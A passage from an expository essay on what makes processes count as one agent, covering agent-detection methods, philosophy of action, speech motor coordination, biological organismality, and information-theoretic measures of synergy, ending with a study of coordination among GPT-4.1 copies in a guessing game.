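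P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

We average the probability of the behaviour over all the goals under consideration for the agent explanation, and over all the rules for the device explanation. An explanation does badly if only a few of its many versions fit what happened. For instance, if we explained a falling stone by its desire to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path, whereas Newton's laws predict the parabola directly.

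Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. They modelled the triangle as an agent that tries to reach one of the balloons and occasionally makes mistakes, and as a device whose next move depends on its last move and what is directly in front of it. The device has 24 combinations of these inputs and four possible moves for each, which gives about 280 trillion possible rules.

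| What the triangle does | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device, almost certainly |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent, with a probability of about 99.9% |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent, almost certainly |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device, almost certainly |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device, with a probability of 92% |

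The inefficient route to the blue balloon counts as strong evidence of a goal because the balloon is hard to reach and few simple rules would lead there. The result for random movement is less informative because the method only allows two explanations, and neither fits random movement well.

In another test, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon but turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. The method classifies the triangle as an agent if it allows agents to switch between the four possible goals. If each agent must keep one of those goals throughout, the device explanation fits the same path better.

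The method also gives a different result from Kenton and colleagues' definition for programs that have finished learning. Orseau and colleagues discuss a neural network that plays the board game Go at a high level by reacting to each position, without looking ahead. Describing it as a device would require a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so they consider it a strong candidate for an agent. But if somebody reversed the rules so that the loser won, the network would keep playing the same moves, so under the definition in *Discovering Agents* it is not an agent unless the training that produced it is included.

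Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the older method. If a system makes only one choice between two options, the description "go right" is already so short that no goal could explain the choice more briefly. The method also looks only at what a system actually does, so it could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. The first objection is convincing for tiny examples but matters less for long sequences of behaviour. The second is harder to answer, because the rock and a plug that adjusts to the width of the pipe behave identically until the width changes. But we can often only observe a system. The consequences of a wild animal's actions, for example, are harder to change than those of a simulated mouse's actions.

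### What the tests need from outside

Orseau and colleagues say they assume a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs. They fixed the triangle's position, its moves and what it sees before the calculation began. *Discovering Agents* requires less, since it doesn't assume which variables are decisions or goals. But somebody still has to choose the variables, specify how to measure and change each one, and make sure the system has a fair chance to learn about the changes. Kenton and colleagues recommend choosing variables that an agent could use to influence things or that matter in their own right. This is sensible, but it requires some idea of what the agent is and what it might want. Using a Markov blanket also requires somebody to supply the variables and a reason to prefer one blanket to the many others.

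Otto's trip to the museum shows what is still missing. Suppose a model includes the address Otto writes down, what the page shows the next day, the street he walks to, and whether he reaches the museum. If the museum moved and Otto heard about it in time, he would write a different address and walk to a different street, so the procedure would label the writing and the walking as decisions of one agent whose goal is to reach the museum. The way the page holds ink wouldn't change, so the procedure would label what the page shows as a chance variable.

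This doesn't show that the page is outside the agent. The way Otto's retinas respond to light wouldn't change either, so a variable for what they register would also be a chance variable, and his eyes are presumably part of him. The procedure assigns only decisions and utilities to agents, so it can be used to determine that an agent made the trip and which variables were its decisions, but not whether the eyes and the page belong to it.

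## Coordination as the criterion for a single agent

If the handwriting in Otto's notebook is too small to read, he brings the page closer, the lenses in his eyes change shape to focus on it, and his pupils shrink, which sharpens the image. His lenses and pupils don't decide anything, so a procedure based on finding decisions misses them. But they adjust to what his hand does, and his hand adjusts to what his eyes can see clearly, while the pavement under his feet doesn't change in response to his eyes.

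This difference suggests that processes belong to one agent, relative to a task, to the degree that they adjust to one another to accomplish it.

Agent foundations doesn't seem to have a standard statement of this idea. The web page *Agent*, which describes one research programme's model of agents, starts with a boundary and adds channels for input and output, a model of the world, a representation of values and a way of choosing actions. On this model, acting on purpose, or for reasons, unifies these parts. This doesn't give us a way to find out whether two particular processes are working for the same purpose.

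Suppose Ana and Ben's task is to carry a sofa up a staircase without hitting the walls. When Ana stumbles and her end drops, Ben lowers his end to keep the sofa level, and Ana would do the same for him. These adjustments make the sofa less likely to hit a wall than if the other person had carried on as before. They also depend on the task. If the two were throwing the sofa into a skip, Ben might respond to the same stumble by pushing the sofa.

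The criterion requires that a disturbance to either process tends to change the other, that this change makes the outcome more likely, and that the change would have been different if a different outcome had been at stake. These conditions can be met to different degrees. For example, Ben may be able to make up for a stumble but not for a sprained ankle.

Coupling is much easier to find than coordination. A staircase bends under people carrying a sofa up it, but it would bend just as much if they were carrying the sofa down. Two processes can be correlated without either influencing the other. People in two houses may turn on their lights at the same time every evening because it gets dark, but if a bulb fails in one house, nobody in the other does anything about it.

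Cooperation is closer to coordination, but people can have either without the other. Two neighbours who agree to paint one side of a fence each, and do it on different days, cooperate without adjusting to each other's brushstrokes. Two drivers who detest each other still coordinate when they slow down or swerve to avoid a collision.

Whether a system counts as a single agent depends on the task. If Ana and Ben cook separate dinners, neither makes up for the other's burnt onions, so they are two agents for that task. Like the example of the airliner's cockpit, the criterion also leaves open whether the system has a goal of its own.

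### Guidance while the body moves

Philosophers of action have long used adjustment to distinguish what an agent does from what merely happens to it. On the view they usually associate with Donald Davidson, a movement is an action if the agent's intention or reasons caused it. Harry Frankfurt argues in *The Problem of Action* (1978) that no such cause is enough. He imagines a man at a party who intends to spill his drink to signal his accomplices to begin a robbery. The thought makes him so anxious that his hand shakes and the drink spills. His intention caused the spill, but spilling the drink wasn't his action.

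Frankfurt looks instead at what happens while the body moves. He calls a movement purposive if its course is open to adjustments that compensate for interference, and he counts it as an action if the agent guides it. An agent can guide a movement without intervening in it. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and never touch the brake, but he is still in control because he would brake or steer if he had to. The robber at the party lacked this control over his shaking hand.

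A person's pupils widen when the light fades. Frankfurt accepts that this movement is purposive, but he argues that it is guided by a mechanism inside the person, not by the person herself, and that she can't be identified with that mechanism. So a process can compensate for disturbances without being something the agent does.

This is compatible with a criterion based on compensation, because the criterion is about which processes belong together, and an agent can have parts whose movements it doesn't guide. The widening of Otto's pupils isn't one of his actions, but his pupils can still be part of the system that reads the address, because they adjust along with his lenses and his hand. If the only task is to keep the amount of light on the retina steady, the relevant system is much smaller and may leave out his hand.

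Frankfurt's other example compares a spider walking across the ground with one whose legs move in the same way because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. Only the first spider is acting. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of lecture slides, quotes his claim that we draw the same contrast for people. If so, a general account of action can't rely on sophisticated intentions, because spiders don't have any.

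*Don't Spiders Have Intentions?*, from the same lectures, raises the objection that spiders do have intentions. It quotes Buehler's opinion that spiders very likely lack conceptual intentions, although many animals without them control their behaviour flexibly. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, complains more broadly that philosophers who start with intentional human action struggle to say anything positive about simpler agents.

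Frankfurt's example fits the coordination criterion well. To tell the two spiders apart, we could block one leg with a pebble. The free spider's other legs would adjust their steps to get it past the pebble. For the spider on strings, the boy's fingers would have to make the adjustment, so the system that keeps that spider moving includes the boy.

But Frankfurt doesn't explain what makes some guidance the agent's own. He separates the person from the mechanism that widens her pupils but gives no general rule for doing so. Later philosophers have extended his account to habitual and automatic actions, and *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) argues that all the versions proposed so far are problematic.

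### The whole organism

Tyler Burge's *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009) proposes such a rule and applies it even to creatures without minds. On his account, an organism acts when it behaves as a whole in a coordinated way that serves a function, and when the behaviour comes from its central behavioural capacities, not just from a subsystem. Burge counts a paramecium's swimming as agency, for example, because the coordinated beating of its thousands of tiny hairs moves the whole cell. Digestion also serves the paramecium, but it happens inside the cell and is not something the cell does as a whole.

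The "natural norms" of his title are standards of success set by what a behaviour is for, whether or not anybody accepts or knows about them. A paramecium that swims into poison does badly by such a standard.

A person can act by raising one finger, so "the whole organism" can't mean every part of it. Burge therefore needs the idea of central capacities, but it isn't obvious what is central in a creature without a brain. In a paramecium, the nucleus is one candidate, but it doesn't direct the beating of the hairs that move the cell. When the cell bumps into something, an electrical change across its membrane makes the hairs reverse their beat, and the cell backs away. The hairs work together without a central controller. Mutual adjustment therefore explains better than a centre does why the swimming belongs to the cell, but it doesn't rule out that digestion is coordinated in its own way,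 for its own task.

### Pulling on the jaw in the middle of a word

Speech provides unusually direct evidence of this kind of adjustment. To make a "b", a speaker has to close the lips. The jaw, lower lip and upper lip all contribute, and many combinations of their movements will work. In the early 1980s, J. A. Scott Kelso and colleagues tested what happens when one of these parts suddenly can't contribute as usual.

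Speakers repeatedly said "bab" (to rhyme with "cab") or "baz" (to rhyme with "jazz"). On occasional, unpredictable trials, a device tugged the jaw downwards as it rose for the last consonant. The researchers recorded jaw and lip movements and the electrical activity of lip and tongue muscles. Elliot Saltzman and Kelso summarise the results in Haskins Laboratories' *Status Report on Speech Research* (1983).

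| Word | What the last sound needs | Upper lip after the tug | Tongue after the tug |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bab" | Closed lips | Moves more, with more muscle activity | Normal activity |
| "baz" | Tongue close to the palate | Normal movement | More muscle activity |

The speakers began compensating 20 to 30 milliseconds after the tug. People take several times longer to react deliberately to a touch, so the speakers can't have decided to compensate.

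Kelso, Tuller, Vatikiotis-Bateson and Fowler published the full study in 1984. The lips compensated on the first trial with a tug, so the speakers hadn't learned to do this during the experiment, and nobody could hear anything wrong with the words. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the timing of the tug. The upper lip responded only if the jaw was rising to close the mouth.

The upper lip's response depends on the outcome at stake, as coordination requires. A fixed mechanical link between the jaw and the lip couldn't produce these results, because it would move the lip in both words and in both phases of the movement.

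Researchers in this tradition call a group of muscles or joints that works as a unit for a particular task a "coordinative structure". Saltzman and Kelso describe how the same limb can become part of different units, so that an arm may serve as a retriever, a puncher or a polisher. Masapollo and Nittrouer (2023) apply the term to the precisely timed movements of the lips, jaw and tongue that listeners rely on to recover the sounds of speech. Which parts belong to a unit depends on the task, even though all the parts lie inside one body.

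### A spring that depends on the word

It may seem odd that the lips can make up for the jaw without anything working out how. Saltzman and Munhall (1989), in *A Dynamical Approach to Gestural Patterning in Speech Production*, describe a model that shows how this could happen. It treats the gap between the lips like a weight on a damped spring that comes to rest when the mouth is closed. If *z* is the size of the gap, *z*₀ is the target size, and *b* and *k* are fixed numbers for the damping and the stiffness, then, taking the weight as one unit,

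acceleration of *z* = −*b* × (velocity of *z*) − *k* × (*z* − *z*₀).

The equation specifies how the gap should change but not how far the jaw and each lip should move. Suppose the gap is 12 millimetres, and the jaw usually closes 6 of them, the lower lip 4 and the upper lip 2. If the jaw stops after 3, the gap stays too wide, so the spring keeps pulling until the two lips have closed 9 millimetres between them instead of 6. When the modellers froze the simulated jaw, both lips immediately began to compensate and the mouth closed, without any change to the equation or its settings.

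But a damped spring settles at its resting point much as the marble settles in its bowl, so critics could fairly doubt that a lip movement has any more of a goal than the marble does.

The difference is that the model's springs depend on the sound the speaker needs to make. For "b", a spring acts on the gap between the lips, and for other sounds, springs act on the tongue. It is as if somebody kept exchanging the marble's bowl for one whose lowest point was where the marble needed to go. The way the lips and jaw adjust to each other depends on whether the speaker needs a "b".

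This lets us distinguish the pendulum above a magnet from the water in a mammal's blood, which Bedau considered no more coordinated than the pendulum. Gravity and the magnet would act the same way if some other outcome were at stake. The kidneys' response is also largely fixed within one animal's lifetime, so over a few days the two cases are alike. Over many generations, however, natural selection has changed how kidneys respond to suit different animals' needs. Desert rodents, for example, can produce extremely concentrated urine. Whether the blood system is coordinated therefore depends on whether we include the process that shaped it, as it did for the thermostat in *Discovering Agents*.

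USC's *Evidence for Coordinative Structures*, a teaching summary, also concludes that the parts must cooperate directly, since 20 milliseconds leaves no time for an "executive" to manage the response. That seems right about the response itself, but something set up the cooperation beforehand, when the speaker began to say "bab" and not "baz". The experiment shows that an executive needn't handle each disturbance, but it doesn't rule out the existence of one.

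Kollia (1993) measured the jaw, the lips and the soft palate in *Gradation of jaw perturbation effects on mandibular, labial, and velar kinematics*, and reported that the response also gets weaker further from the disturbance. This is one reason to treat membership of a coordinated system as a matter of degree.

The evidence is weaker in ordinary speech. If the lips and jaw share the work, one should do more whenever another happens to do less, even without a tug. Lofqvist and Gracco (1994), in *Control of lip closure in stop consonant production*, note that such trade-offs have been hard to find in normal speech, partly for methodological reasons. Perhaps the parts mostly follow a routine and compensate only when something goes wrong. They would then resemble Frankfurt's coasting driver, who is in control of the car even when he isn't intervening. If so, we could watch a coordinated system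 for a long time before seeing its parts compensate for one another.

### Shared interests among the parts

Biologists and philosophers have used the absence of conflicting interests among a system's parts as a test of unity. Ants in a colony or spouses may well have interests that could conflict, unlike the jaw and the lips.

In *Beyond society*, Queller and Strassmann (2009) propose near-unanimous cooperation as the defining trait of organisms. They note that all organisms descend from groups of simpler units. Complex cells descend from simpler cells that joined together, and animal bodies from loose groups of cells. Queller and Strassmann place groups on a grid with cooperation along one side and conflict along the other.

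| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Much cooperation | Organisms | Societies |
| Little cooperation | Simple groups | Competitors |

Queller and Strassmann conclude from the grid that an organism's parts don't have to touch, come from a single cell or belong to the same species. A honeybee colony can be an organism even though its members fly off in different directions every morning. In *Problems of multi-species organisms*, the two biologists apply the definition to partnerships between species and require that the parts have *evolved* to be highly cooperative with very little conflict.

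Bodies have so little internal conflict because an animal's cells are normally copies of one fertilised egg, so a cell that helps another to reproduce is helping copies of its own genes. *The social organism* quotes the evolutionary theorist W. D. Hamilton's prediction that a group of such copies should show no competition that harms the group. Mutations create conflict, and a tumour forms when some cells multiply at the expense of the rest. In an interview published by the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin (2019), Strassmann describes an organism as something that keeps its inner conflicts well under control, a description that allows for an occasional tumour.

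Still, parts can share interests without coordinating. If we divide genetically identical bacteria between two flasks in different laboratories, their evolutionary interests agree perfectly, but nothing in one flask makes up for a disturbance in the other. Queller and Strassmann would presumably put the two populations among the simple groups, since they don't cooperate. Low conflict explains why coordination can last, since parts with opposed interests will sooner or later stop making up for one another, but it doesn't show that the parts coordinate.

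A position on the grid also describes a group at only one moment. *Contextual organismality* criticises the grid for this and recommends studying the ecological processes that strengthen or dissolve a group's unity. A colony might look like an organism in June, when food is plentiful, and like a set of competitors in March, when food is scarce.

The philosopher Samir Okasha applies a similar test to agency in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). Biologists often describe an organism as an agent that wants to survive and reproduce. Okasha argues that this makes sense only if the organism has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits have evolved to complement one another and contribute to a single overall goal. A bird's hollow bones, wing muscles and sharp eyes all help it to survive and leave offspring. But while a copy of a gene normally gets into half of an organism's sperm or eggs,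 some get into more, sometimes by destroying the sperm that lack them. If such genes shaped most of an organism's traits, we could not attribute a single goal to it.

A project summary by the John Templeton Foundation argues that real organisms are not unified agents, because they contain mutated cells and foreign microbes, and that they need much of this diversity to function. A cow, for example, needs its gut microbes to digest grass, but the microbes also produce their own offspring. The cow and its microbes work together to digest the grass, but they may not work together on how much of its energy goes to the cow. Judging coordination task by task handles this case better than a single verdict on whether the cow is unified.

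### Agents larger and smaller than a person

Carol Rovane goes further than the biologists and argues that even a human being need not be one agent. In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), she argues that an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to overall rational unity. Such unity means considering everything from a single point of view, removing contradictions, deciding what would be best all things considered, and acting on that decision. People make this commitment because some projects require it.

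Such a project can include only part of a human life or extend over several lives. Suppose two sisters run a restaurant and settle every question about it by pooling what they know and asking what would be best for the restaurant. If they act on the answers, then on Rovane's view the restaurant has its own point of view, and the sisters together may be a single agent. Suppose one sister also works as a judge, and in court she refuses to consider what would be good for the restaurant. If she reasons separately in each role and doesn't try to reconcile the two, her body may contain more than one agent.

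Rovane's condition is narrower than coordination because it excludes a paramecium, which can't commit itself to anything. It also concerns reasoning more than movement. The two sisters could agree on every decision and still drop plates because neither watches where the other is going. A well-drilled pair of waiters might never collide, yet disagree about everything. Rovane would consider the sisters unified, but under the coordination criterion the waiters are more unified, at least for the task of carrying plates. Neither judgment seems wrong, because they concern different tasks. Deciding what to do is also a task, and the sisters do it by adjusting to each other's reasons.

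Her account raises the question of who makes the commitment. If the sisters make it as two agents, the larger agent depends on two smaller ones that already existed. If the larger agent makes it, that agent must exist before the commitment that creates it. Coordination avoids this problem because two processes can adjust to each other without anyone having committed to it.

### Opponents, markets, dancers and smokers

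To count as a single agent, parts must adjust to each other in ways that make success at the task more likely. Chess opponents adjust to each other more closely than most colleagues do, so a criterion that required only mutual adjustment would count them as one agent. They are separate agents because Black's adjustments make White's winning less likely. If White's attack fails, for example, Black doesn't help to restore it.

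The two chess players do coordinate on a smaller task, getting through a proper game. If a sleeve knocks over a knight, whoever notices puts it back, and if they lose track of whose turn it is, they work it out together. We can call them a coordinated pair for this task, but it would be misleading to call them "an agent" without naming the task.

A market is a harder case. After a bad wheat harvest in one country, the price rises, farmers elsewhere plant more, and bakers look for substitutes. These changes make up for part of the missing wheat without anyone having to intend it. So buyers and sellers seem to coordinate rather well at matching purchases to supplies.

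It is less clear that foreign farmers would adjust differently if a different outcome were at stake. If the government caps the price of wheat so that growing more no longer pays, they stop planting extra wheat even though the shortage is as bad as before, because they were responding to their own profits and relieved the shortage only as a side effect. If the task is to feed everybody, the rising price may even make things worse, since the poorest people can no longer afford bread. The market compensates for some disturbances to some outcomes, but it has a fairly weak kind of unity because its members abandon an outcome once it stops benefiting them.

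Firms seem more unified, because managers can tell people to make up for a shortage whether or not each of them profits from it. The economist Ronald Coase explained in 1937 that firms exist because arranging everything through prices has costs. Galatheus Labs extends this idea to teams, suppliers and software services in a self-published paper, which proposes that boundaries form where the benefits of sharing information and control, in less surprise, delay and error, exceed the added costs. This is a hypothesis about when coordination is worth its costs, and a firm could meet that standard and still coordinate badly.

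Tango partners fit the criterion better. If one lands half a beat late, the other waits and works the delay into the step. Two people who learned the same routine from a video could perform it side by side with their eyes closed, and when nothing went wrong the audience would see the same dance. But if one of them stumbled, the other would dance on alone. The tango partners form a single system for the length of the dance because they adjust to each other, while the other two dancers' movements are only well correlated.

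As with the cockpit, two people dancing a tango perform the task as a unit, but the goal may still belong to each partner separately.

When a person has an inner conflict, the parts of one body work against each other. Someone who has resolved to give up smoking might throw away her cigarettes in the morning and walk to the shop for more in the evening. Her eyes, legs and sense of balance still coordinate smoothly on the walk, but relative to the task of giving up, her efforts in the evening undo those of the morning. If she hides her money from herself in the morning and finds it later, she is behaving rather like the two chess players.

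The criterion supports only the claim that she is less of a single agent for this task than for crossing the road. Concluding that two people live in her body would go too far. Most of her tasks aren't in dispute, and she may have one settled opinion about smoking that she sometimes fails to act on. On Rovane's view, two agents would require two points of view, each committed to reasoning as a unit.

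The post *Managed vs unmanaged agency* suggests one way such conflicts could arise. When a mental process can't achieve something directly, it may start another process to pursue it, and that new process is usually unhelpful if it is completely unconstrained. For example, a person's wish for a coffee before a train journey might start a search for one. Normally the search adjusts to her other plans and stops if the nearest café is an hour away. If it directs her actions without adjusting to those plans, she misses her train for a drink that was supposed to help her through the journey.

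### Does the criterion assume the whole it is looking for?

Burge describes action as behaviour that the whole organism coordinates. If we have to know what the whole organism is before we can recognise its coordination, we can't use coordination to find where the organism ends. The words "so as to achieve it" may also make the criterion circular, because it sounds as though only an agent could do something *so as to* achieve an outcome.

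*Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* raises a related question for theories that explain actions by their mental causes. How do movements that come from mere parts of an agent count as movements that the whole agent performs? The paper answers with a normative account of what self-moving agents are. This answer may be good when we already know what sort of whole the agent is, as with a horse or a human being, but it is less useful for a beaver and its dam.

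Testing for compensation avoids the circularity because we don't have to name the whole first. For the spider whose legs may or may not be on strings, we begin with a list of candidates, such as the eight legs, the boy's ten fingers and a fan in the corner of the room, and an outcome, such as the spider reaching the other side of the table. We block one leg and watch the others. If they take different steps, we let them keep moving but stop them from changing their steps, and check whether the spider still arrives. If it doesn't, their adjustment mattered. We then disturb another leg and check whether the first one adjusts in turn. Finally, we change the outcome, for example by putting food on the near side, and see whether the same obstacle now produces a different response.

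We can apply this criterion without knowing that there is such a thing as a spider, because "so as to achieve it" is now a claim about what changes, whether the change helps, and whether it would be different for a different outcome. Kelso and colleagues likewise discovered that the upper lip made up for the jaw in "bab" using only a jaw, some other parts to measure, and a word that had to be pronounced correctly, without a theory of the speaker.

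The researchers had to choose which parts to measure, but the results can show that a part is missing. This matters because a critic could say that choosing the parts already assumes where the whole ends. Researchers who attach sensors only to a speaker's face, for example, have assumed that the speaker ends at her skin. But if the researchers in this experiment had measured only the jaw and lips, they would have found that the speaker still said "baz" when her jaw was tugged, although her upper lip did nothing unusual. Something they hadn't measured must have been compensating for the jaw, which would have led them to look for the tongue.

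Although the test doesn't assume that the processes form a whole, it does have to assume a task. The same tug disturbs a word, a breath and possibly a conversation, and which processes count as part of the system depends on which of these we choose as the task. We may also choose a task that nothing we are observing is pursuing. If no process compensates for any disturbance to the task, that is at least evidence that we have chosen such a task.

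Parts that never adjust pose a different problem. To make a clear "z", a speaker directs a stream of air at her teeth. Her tongue adjusts to her teeth, which is why a lisp from new dentures lasts only a few days, but her teeth don't adjust to anything. For the goal of saying "baz", the teeth seem to have the same status as the staircase under Ana and Ben's sofa. The system could include everything that the coordinated processes adjust to, but then the staircase would count as part of the team moving the sofa.

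Considering a longer period helps a little. The bone around a tooth slowly reshapes itself under pressure, as it does with braces, so the tooth can shift position even if it can't adjust itself. But its enamel contains no living cells and never responds to anything the tongue does. A strict version of the criterion therefore leaves it outside the speaker, even though it has been in her mouth since she was seven.

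## How coordination among parts is measured

Kelso and colleagues had to tug on the jaw in the middle of a word to find out whether the upper lip would compensate. Many systems are hard to disturb like this, so researchers have looked for signs of coordination in how a system's parts vary when nobody interferes with them.

### Variation that leaves the outcome alone

Nobody makes a movement exactly the same way twice. In 1999, John Scholz and Gregor Schöner introduced a method for testing whether this variation affects the movement's outcome, and applied it to people standing up from a chair.

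Suppose a person has to press on a plate with two fingers so that the forces add up to 10 newtons. On three trials, the fingers press with 4 and 6 newtons, then 5 and 5, then 6 and 4. Each finger averages 5 newtons. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two fingers' deviations from their averages on a given trial, we can split them into

a part that changes the total: (*d*₁ + *d*₂) ÷ √2

a part that leaves it unchanged: (*d*₁ − *d*₂) ÷ √2.

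On the first trial, *d*₁ is −1 and *d*₂ is +1, so the two parts are 0 and −√2. The variance of each part is the average of its squares over all trials. For the part that leaves the total unchanged, the squares are 2, 0 and 2, so the variance is 1.33. The other part has a variance of zero.

| Forces on each trial (newtons) | Variance that leaves the total unchanged | Variance that alters the total |
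|---|---|---|
| 4+6, 5+5, 6+4 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 4+4, 5+5, 6+6 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 4+4, 4+6, 6+4, 6+6 | 1 | 1 |

Each finger varies by the same amount in both of the first two rows, so we couldn't tell these cases apart by studying the fingers separately. In the last row, the fingers vary independently, and the variance that leaves the total unchanged equals the variance that changes it. If the variance that leaves the total unchanged is clearly larger, the fingers seem to be compensating for each other. Scholz and Schöner called the set of combinations with the right total the "uncontrolled manifold", because the person doesn't need to control which of them she uses.

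We have to specify the task before we can calculate any of this. If the person's task had been to press equally hard with both fingers, all the variation in the first row would be error and all the variation in the second row would be harmless. We would then conclude the opposite about how well the fingers worked together, even though the forces were the same.

We can compare several candidate tasks, as Scholz and Schöner did when they asked whether people keep the path of their centre of mass or of their head steadier as they stand up. But in any data set, some combination of the measurements varies no more than any other, so a search through all combinations will always find one that could be called the task.

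The method can also indicate coordination where there is none. Suppose a shelf rests on two brackets and carries a jar that weighs 10 newtons. If we ignore the shelf's own weight, the brackets will carry 4 and 6 newtons, then 5 and 5, then 6 and 4, as we move the jar along the shelf. These are the figures in the first row, but the brackets would share the load the same way whatever anyone wanted from the shelf. The person could share the force differently if we gave her another task.

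### Information that no single part gives

Variances suit forces and joint angles, but we may also want to study parts that can only be on or off, or whose effects don't simply add up. For these, researchers often use information theory. The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain we are about its value:

H(X) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where we add up over all the values that X can take and *p* is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between two variables, which we met in connection with Markov blankets, is then

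I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two taken together.

Many staircases have a light with one switch at the top and another at the bottom. The light is on when one switch is up and the other is down.

| Top switch | Bottom switch | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Off |
| Up | Down | On |
| Down | Up | On |
| Down | Down | Off |

Logicians call this relation "exclusive or", and Watson's small neural network had to learn it. Suppose people flip the switches at random, so all four rows are equally likely. The top switch and the light each have an entropy of 1 bit. Their joint entropy is 2 bits, because all four combinations of switch and light are equally likely. The top switch therefore gives us 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits about the light, and the same is true of the bottom switch. But the two switches together have an entropy of 2 bits, and adding the light doesn't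 increase it, because the switches determine whether the light is on. Together they give us 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 bit about the light, which is its full entropy.

In 2010, Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed a general way of separating such cases, called partial information decomposition. It divides the information that two sources give about a target into four amounts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

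Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. The information X₁ provides by itself, I(X₁; Y), is the redundant amount plus the amount unique to X₁, and likewise for X₂. For the staircase light, both sums are zero, so the whole bit is synergistic. If two thermometers always show the same temperature, all the information they provide about the room is redundant.

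Most cases are less clear because there are three equations and four unknown amounts, so researchers have to choose how to calculate one of them. Suppose a safe opens only if two people turn their keys, and each turns hers half the time, independently of the other. Each key gives about 0.31 bits about whether the safe is open, and the two together give 0.81. According to one popular rule, the redundancy equals what the less informative source gives, so it is 0.31 bits here and the synergy is 0.5. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, analyze the same logical relation by calculating how much one could reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about either input, and get 0.31 bits of synergy. They say that no rule is best for every purpose, since some of the properties researchers want from such a rule contradict each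 other.

### Ten language models and a hidden number

Developers often connect several AI language models into a team and describe the team as more than the sum of its parts. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tried to measure when this is true, using a guessing game that earlier researchers had designed for people.

Ten copies of a model each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The players can't communicate, see one another's guesses or know how many players there are. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 63. If everyone guesses 6, the sum is 60, and if everyone then moves up to 7, the sum is 70. Players who all behave alike will keep alternating between too low and too high. To win, they have to guess different numbers, for example seven guessing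 6 and three guessing 7.

Riedl compared three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and told the models to guess the midpoint of the range still possible. The persona prompt also gave each player a character, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The theory-of-mind prompt kept the characters and also told the models to think about what others might guess and to complement the group. Because this prompt asked for coordination, any coordination that followed was not spontaneous. The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 200 groups per prompt.

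For the analysis, Riedl replaced each guess with its distance from an equal share of the target. With a target of 63, a guess of 7 is 0.7 above the equal share of 6.3. Most games were too short for detailed statistics, so for most of the analysis Riedl recorded only whether each value was relatively high or low. In the formulas below, Xᵢ is this value for player *i*, V is the group's error (the sum of the guesses minus the target), and a dash marks the next round.

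The *pairwise* measure asks how well two players' current guesses predict their next ones:

I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ; Xᵢ′, Xⱼ′) = redundant + unique to *i* + unique to *j* + synergistic.

Riedl calculated the synergistic amount for all 45 pairs in a group and took the median.

The *whole-system* measure asks whether the group's error predicts its own next value better than the players' separate predictions added together:

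S = I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + I(X₂; V′) + … + I(X₁₀; V′)].

A score above zero suggests synergy, but a score below zero doesn't rule it out. If all ten players moved in step and each perfectly predicted whether the next error would be high or low, the score would be 1 − 10 = −9, because the formula subtracts the same bit ten times.

The *triplet* measures concern any three players:

I₃ = I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ; V′)

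G₃ = I₃ − the most that any two of the three give.

I₃ measures how well three players' guesses predict the group's next error, and G₃ shows whether all three predict that error better than the best pair does.

Short games can produce positive scores by chance, so Riedl compared each score with scores from scrambled data. One test shuffled the guesses among the players within each round. This keeps every round's sum but destroys any lasting difference between players, so a group whose score depends on fixed roles should score lower after the shuffle. The other test cut the game into short blocks of rounds and shuffled the blocks, keeping all the players' guesses for each round together. This preserves the roles but disrupts how the game developed over time.

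The rules of the game can also make players' guesses predictable from one another, even if no player considers the others, because each player's next guess depends on feedback that depends on everyone's last guess. Riedl therefore also compared the groups with simulated players who guess the midpoint each time and can generally win only if the target is divisible by the number of players.

### What the groups did

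| GPT-4.1 groups | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Whole-system score above zero | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less clearly |
| Triplets predict the next error (I₃) | No | No | Yes |
| Triplets predict it better than their best pair (G₃) | Slightly | No | No |

Riedl concludes that all the groups were capable of synergy, but that only the theory-of-mind prompt turned them into integrated units working towards the target. Players with characters were more likely to develop steady habits of their own, such as guessing high, and the theory-of-mind prompt strengthened this tendency. One player reasoned that its guess of 8 would cover the low end in case another player picked 9 or 10. A third player added no gain, which suggests that these groups held together because their members were aligned with the same feedback,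 not because of a pattern that only three or more players could form.

The evidence for synergy is weaker than it looks from the table. Only about 3.5% of the groups had a significant whole-system score when tested one at a time, and chance alone should produce about 5%, so the evidence for whole-system synergy depends on tests that pool all the groups. The pairwise measure also depends on the choice of baseline. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and removed simple trends over time, the plain and persona groups still showed synergy and the theory-of-mind groups didn't. When the baseline was the mechanical players, only the theory-of-mind groups showed synergy. Riedl trusts the comparison with mechanical players more, with good reason, because it accounts for the feedback that all players share. But since every result reverses with the baseline, we shouldn't rely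 much on any one of them.

The prompts also made no significant difference to how often the GPT-4.1 groups won. In the first ten rounds, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted winning, but groups with more of both tended to do better. Riedl's explanation is that redundancy keeps the players aimed at the same target while synergy lets them contribute different things. The evidence that the theory-of-mind prompt helped groups win by increasing synergy fell just short of the usual standard of significance.

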